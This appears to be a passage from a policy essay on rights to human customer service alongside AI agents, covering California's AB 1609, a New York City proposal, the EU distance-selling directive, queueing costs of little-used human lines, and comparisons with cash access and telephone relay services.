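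Surveys like these partly reflect how bad current systems are. Doctorow (2026), in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, argues that companies mostly use AI for tasks they don't care about doing well. If so, customers have learned to distrust cheap chatbots, and their survey answers are a poor guide to how they would respond to a capable agent.

Scenario experiments can hold the quality of the decision constant. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered human judges fairer than AI judges. The difference had more to do with how accurate and thorough people thought the judges were than with empathy, and a hearing or an understandable decision could offset it. A preference based on perceived accuracy and thoroughness should shrink as AI's reputation improves.

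Bigman and Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018) reports nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and the military. People disliked machines making moral decisions even when the outcome was good, and describing the machine as more expert did not reliably remove the dislike.

### What people choose

People behave differently when a choice has consequences. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. When the employer let applicants choose between a human interviewer and an AI one, 78% chose the AI. Human recruiters still decided whom to hire, so those who chose the AI gave up only the contact with a human interviewer.

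An experiment on selling loans, reported in *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), points the other way. It covered more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient human staff, but purchases fell by about 80% when the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a machine.

People are often glad to end a sales call, and job applicants may have suspected that a human interviewer would be biased, so neither experiment shows what a benefits claimant would choose. Together they suggest that people do prefer a human, but that this preference depends heavily on the task and on how long the human option takes. If the automated service is quick and good, most people will probably choose it. Few will then use the opt-out, even though many more are glad that it exists.

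### California's right to reach a person

A new California law, AB 1609, requires large companies to provide human customer service. Governor Newsom signed it on 28 September 2026 (*Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards*, 2026), and customers can rely on it from 1 January (PYMNTS, *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, 2026).

The statute, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally and to customers whose account address is in California. These businesses may not present a chatbot as a human. During regular business hours, they must let customers ask for a person through an ordinary command, a menu choice or a spoken request on every customer service platform they offer.

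The company must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes or to give the customer a specific appointment within one business day. Once a person has answered, the company must try to keep each hold to 15 minutes and the total wait to an hour. Pharmacies can instead return a call within one business hour.

The appointment option weakens the law's 15-minute rule, because a company could schedule every request for the next business day. A customer whose card stopped working on Friday afternoon might then not speak to anyone until Monday.

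Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers cannot sue under it. A company is liable for up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one. It satisfies the good-faith requirement if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. As with Colorado's human review, the right could weaken if human service came to seem unreasonably expensive compared with AI.

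The exemptions are broad. They cover:

- hospitals, when they communicate about care, billing, insurance or prior authorisation
- credit bureaus
- telephone and water services that comply with existing state rules
- lines that serve only employees or other businesses.

The law also excludes free services. It applies only to private businesses, so it doesn't cover public agencies either. The patient whose record contained her dog's prescriptions could not have used it against her hospital, and Anna could not use it against her benefits agency.

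### What the companies objected to

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, who introduced the bill, originally wanted a person to answer within five minutes (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026). GovTech reports that lobbyists at one point asked for up to an hour and that Zbur compromised. The Communications Workers of America sponsored the bill, so it was also a way to protect jobs.

CalChamber (2026), which led a coalition of business groups, called the hold limits arbitrary and the $10,000 fines far too high for isolated errors by staff. It also wanted companies to be able to use AI before a customer could ask for a person. The companies won exemptions for business lines and a promise that those without a telephone service would not have to open one. The hold limits and fines remained, though the limits require only a good-faith effort.

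InternetWorks, a technology trade group, warned that offering a chatbot to a few users could oblige a company to provide human support to all its users, which would push companies back to static help pages. This objection was already weak, because the version of the bill before the committee excluded free services and covered customer service by telephone as well as by chatbot. The group had a better point about speed, since staff working against a clock may try to end a call before solving the problem.

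Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) also criticised the response times as too rigid. A storm can multiply an airline's calls within an hour, and to answer all of them within 15 minutes, a company would have to employ many people who would otherwise be idle. The final law deals with this by excusing emergencies and unforeseen circumstances and allowing appointments.

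New York City has proposed a broader rule. It would apply to any company doing business in the city whose customer service is entirely or substantially automated, according to Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. Companies would have to disclose the automation, offer a person, and stop repeatedly sending people to menus that don't answer their questions. Fines would range from $525 for a first violation to $3,500 for a third. The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November.

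### Banking and finance in Europe

The EU already gives people a right to human contact when they buy financial services at a distance, such as a loan taken out through a website. Under the text of the 2023 directive published by the Council of the EU, a customer dealing with a chatbot, automated adviser or similar tool can obtain human intervention before signing the contract. The explanatory recitals add that this must be free and available during business hours. The trader has to prove that it complied.

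After the customer has signed, the right applies only "in justified cases". The recitals mention renewals, major difficulties and questions about the terms, as well as avoiding an undue burden on the trader. This arrangement suits someone choosing a mortgage better than someone who has fallen behind on one. Under the directive, the person the customer reaches is there to explain the contract, and the trader need not give her power to change it.

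The European Union's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023) required member states to apply the rules from 19 June 2026. Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) explains that Ireland has put the right into its consumer law. Spain went further in December 2025 with a general customer-service law that stops large companies from relying only on automated answering.

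### Why a small channel gets expensive

A law can require a company to keep a human line open, but the economics of that line change as people stop using it. Suppose a company has 10 million customers and keeps the line open 50 hours a week for 50 weeks a year. Calls last ten minutes on average and arrive at random, and each employee costs $60 an hour, the same rate as in the cost model. The company wants to answer at least 95% of calls within 15 minutes. A standard queueing formula gives the number of staff it needs:

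| Share of customers who call once a year | Calls per hour | Staff on duty | Cost per call | Cost per customer of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 69 | $10.35 | $1.04 |
| 1% | 40 | 9 | $13.50 | 13.5 cents |
| 0.1% | 4 | 2 | $30 | 3 cents |
| 0.01% | 0.4 | 1 | $150 | 1.5 cents |

Large teams are efficient because somebody is nearly always about to finish a call. A lone employee has to sit idle most of the time, or callers will have to wait for each other's calls to finish. The cost per call therefore rises about fifteenfold as use falls from 10% to 0.01%. The table leaves out training, managers and software, which would make the smallest team even more expensive.

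A manager who sees a cost of $150 per call will want to close the line. She might start by shortening its hours or sending calls to less experienced staff. Some callers will then give up and use the chatbot. That raises the cost of each remaining call and makes the next cut easier to defend, so the service can keep shrinking without anyone abolishing the opt-out.

But the total cost falls as fewer people use the line. Spread across all the company's customers, the line costs $1.04 each when many people use it and 1.5 cents when hardly anyone does. A lobbyist can accurately quote the cost per call and a consumer group the cost per customer, but the cost per customer is more relevant to whether a company can afford the line.

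Companies can also share staff. Ten businesses with one idle employee each could share a call centre and need far fewer people in total, provided those people knew enough about all ten businesses. There will be workers to hire for some time yet. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.8 million customer service representatives in 2024 and projected a fall of only about 5% over ten years, though the fall may be larger if AI agents keep improving this quickly.

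Choosing a human can also start to look suspicious. Suppose 1% of a bank's customers are fraudsters, and half of all customers, honest or not, prefer to deal with staff. Fraudsters then make up 1% of the people at the counter. If only 2% of honest customers still use the counter, but 20% of fraudsters do because they find people easier to fool than software, fraudsters make up about 9% of the people there, even though the bank has no more fraudsters than before. The bank then has a reason to ask everyone at the counter for extra documents, which delays and embarrasses the honest customers. The Blueprint's promise of an opt-out "without disadvantage" therefore becomes harder to keep as most honest customers stop using the counter.

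### Cash and letters

Cash now accounts for a minority of payments in several rich countries. Like human service, it raises the problem of who maintains an alternative that most people have abandoned. Paying in cash does not mean choosing a human, though, since a self-service till can take coins.

| Channel | Use | Legal position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in Sweden | 39% of people paid for their latest purchase in cash in 2010, 9% in 2020 | The largest banks must provide places to withdraw and deposit cash, but most shops may refuse it | People can get cash more easily than they can spend it |
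| Cash in Britain | More than half of payments in the early 2010s, 12% in 2023 | Large banks must fill serious gaps in access to cash, but shops may refuse it | Shared banking hubs replace some of the closed branches |
| Cash in Norway | About 3% of payments in shops | Since October 2024, consumers have had a stronger right to pay in cash wherever a business serves them in person | The right has grown while use has stayed tiny |
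| Letters in Denmark | 1.4 billion in 2000, 110 million in 2024 | The universal delivery duty ended in 2024 | The state-owned carrier stopped delivering letters at the end of 2025, and a private company took over |

Sweden protected access to cash but not the ability to spend it, so a cash machine within 25 kilometres is little help to someone whose pharmacy takes only cards. A right to human service could fail in the same way if a law guaranteed that a person would answer the phone but not that anyone would have the authority to act on the call.

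In Britain, the *Access to Cash Review* (2019) estimated that the cash system cost about £5 billion a year, most of it fixed, and that over 8 million adults would struggle without cash. People made about 11 billion cash payments in 2018 and 6 billion in 2023. If the total cost had stayed at £5 billion, the cost per payment would have risen from about 45p to 83p. Banks have responded partly by sharing banking hubs, where Post Office staff run a common counter and each of the main banks typically sends one of its own employees one day a week. This is a sensible way to keep a little-used service open, but a customer who needs her own bank to reconsider something may have to wait for the day its employee is there.

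Norway's protection of cash is the best evidence that law can preserve a way of paying after most people have stopped using it. The Norwegian government was partly worried about power cuts and cyberattacks, so people who never carry cash also had a reason to support the law. A similar argument applies to human service, because customers who happily use an AI agent will want a person when it fails. Massachusetts has required shops to take cash since 1978, long before cards dominated, and the rule is still in force.

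The same problem arises when governments move their services online. In June 2022 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled that the state could require online applications for residence permits only if it helped people who had difficulty with the website and offered another route to those who still could not apply. The right to another route depends on need, so it does not protect someone who could use the website but would rather not. This limit reduces the number of people using the alternative and its total cost, but officials have to decide who cannot apply online.

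### Someone who answers and someone who can decide

AB 1609 defines a customer service agent as any natural person who provides direct service or support for the company. The statute does not require the agent to have authority to refund a charge, reopen an account or overrule the software. For example, if a customer who was charged $40 twice reaches an agent in four minutes, the company has complied even if the agent can see only the AI system's conclusion and cannot change it, so the customer gets no refund.

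New York's proposal would produce better data, but it has a similar gap. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, companies would have to count how often the same customer comes back within 72 hours and record whether customers reached a person or only a queue. The records would not show whether the person then corrected the charge. A regulator could close the gap by also requiring companies to report how many conversations with a person changed the outcome and what staff could do without asking a manager.

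Contact alone can still be valuable. A person may notice that a caller is frightened or has misunderstood a letter, and may know which department to call. The applicants in the Philippines, however, made the opposite choice, which may be better when a decision is serious. Someone who has lost an account or a loan probably needs a person with authority more than a pleasant conversation, and might accept an AI system taking down the details if that person then read them.

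### Who pays for the human

A little-used service can last for decades if a law makes someone other than its users pay for it. Since the early 1990s, American telephone companies have had to provide relay services for people with hearing or speech disabilities. In the original service, a human operator types what one caller says and reads aloud what the other types. Users pay no more than for an ordinary call, and the telephone industry pays into a fund that covers the cost. A company can't save money by discouraging its disabled customers from using the service, because it contributes to the fund anyway.

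But the relay law guarantees communication without requiring a human operator. In 2018 the Federal Communications Commission allowed relay services that caption telephone calls to run on speech recognition alone. Many users probably benefited from faster captions and more privacy. A legislature that wants a human involved for another reason, such as to answer for a decision, will have to write that into the law, or the funding may end up supporting better software.

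Without such a law, people may have to pay for human service. The Swedish payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The following year its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that focusing on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people again. He also described human customer service as a "VIP thing".

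A premium service would at least keep some trained people in work, and a company that sold human help to its best customers could hardly claim that nobody was available for the rest. But the people who can pay are often not the ones who need it. A wealthy customer with a clear problem may do well with an AI agent, while someone with little money, poor English and a frozen account may not. AB 1609 already ties human service to payment in a small way by excluding free services, and it does not expressly stop companies from charging for the call. A $5 fee would deter someone disputing a $10 charge. At the 0.1% level of use in the table, the company could instead add three cents a year to every customer's bill.
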